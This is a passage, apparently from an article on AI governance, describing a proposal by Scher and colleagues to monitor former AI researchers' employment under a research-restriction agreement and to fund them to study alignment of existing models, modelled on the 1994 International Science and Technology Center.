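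It should be possible to keep some of those people in practice. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict, compared with a few dozen experienced American weapons designers. Under their agreement, former researchers' employment would be monitored so that none could join a secret project. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A similar programme could pay AI researchers to study the alignment of existing models. This would give them less reason to work for someone who ignored the ban and keep them in practice at the work a restart would need most.
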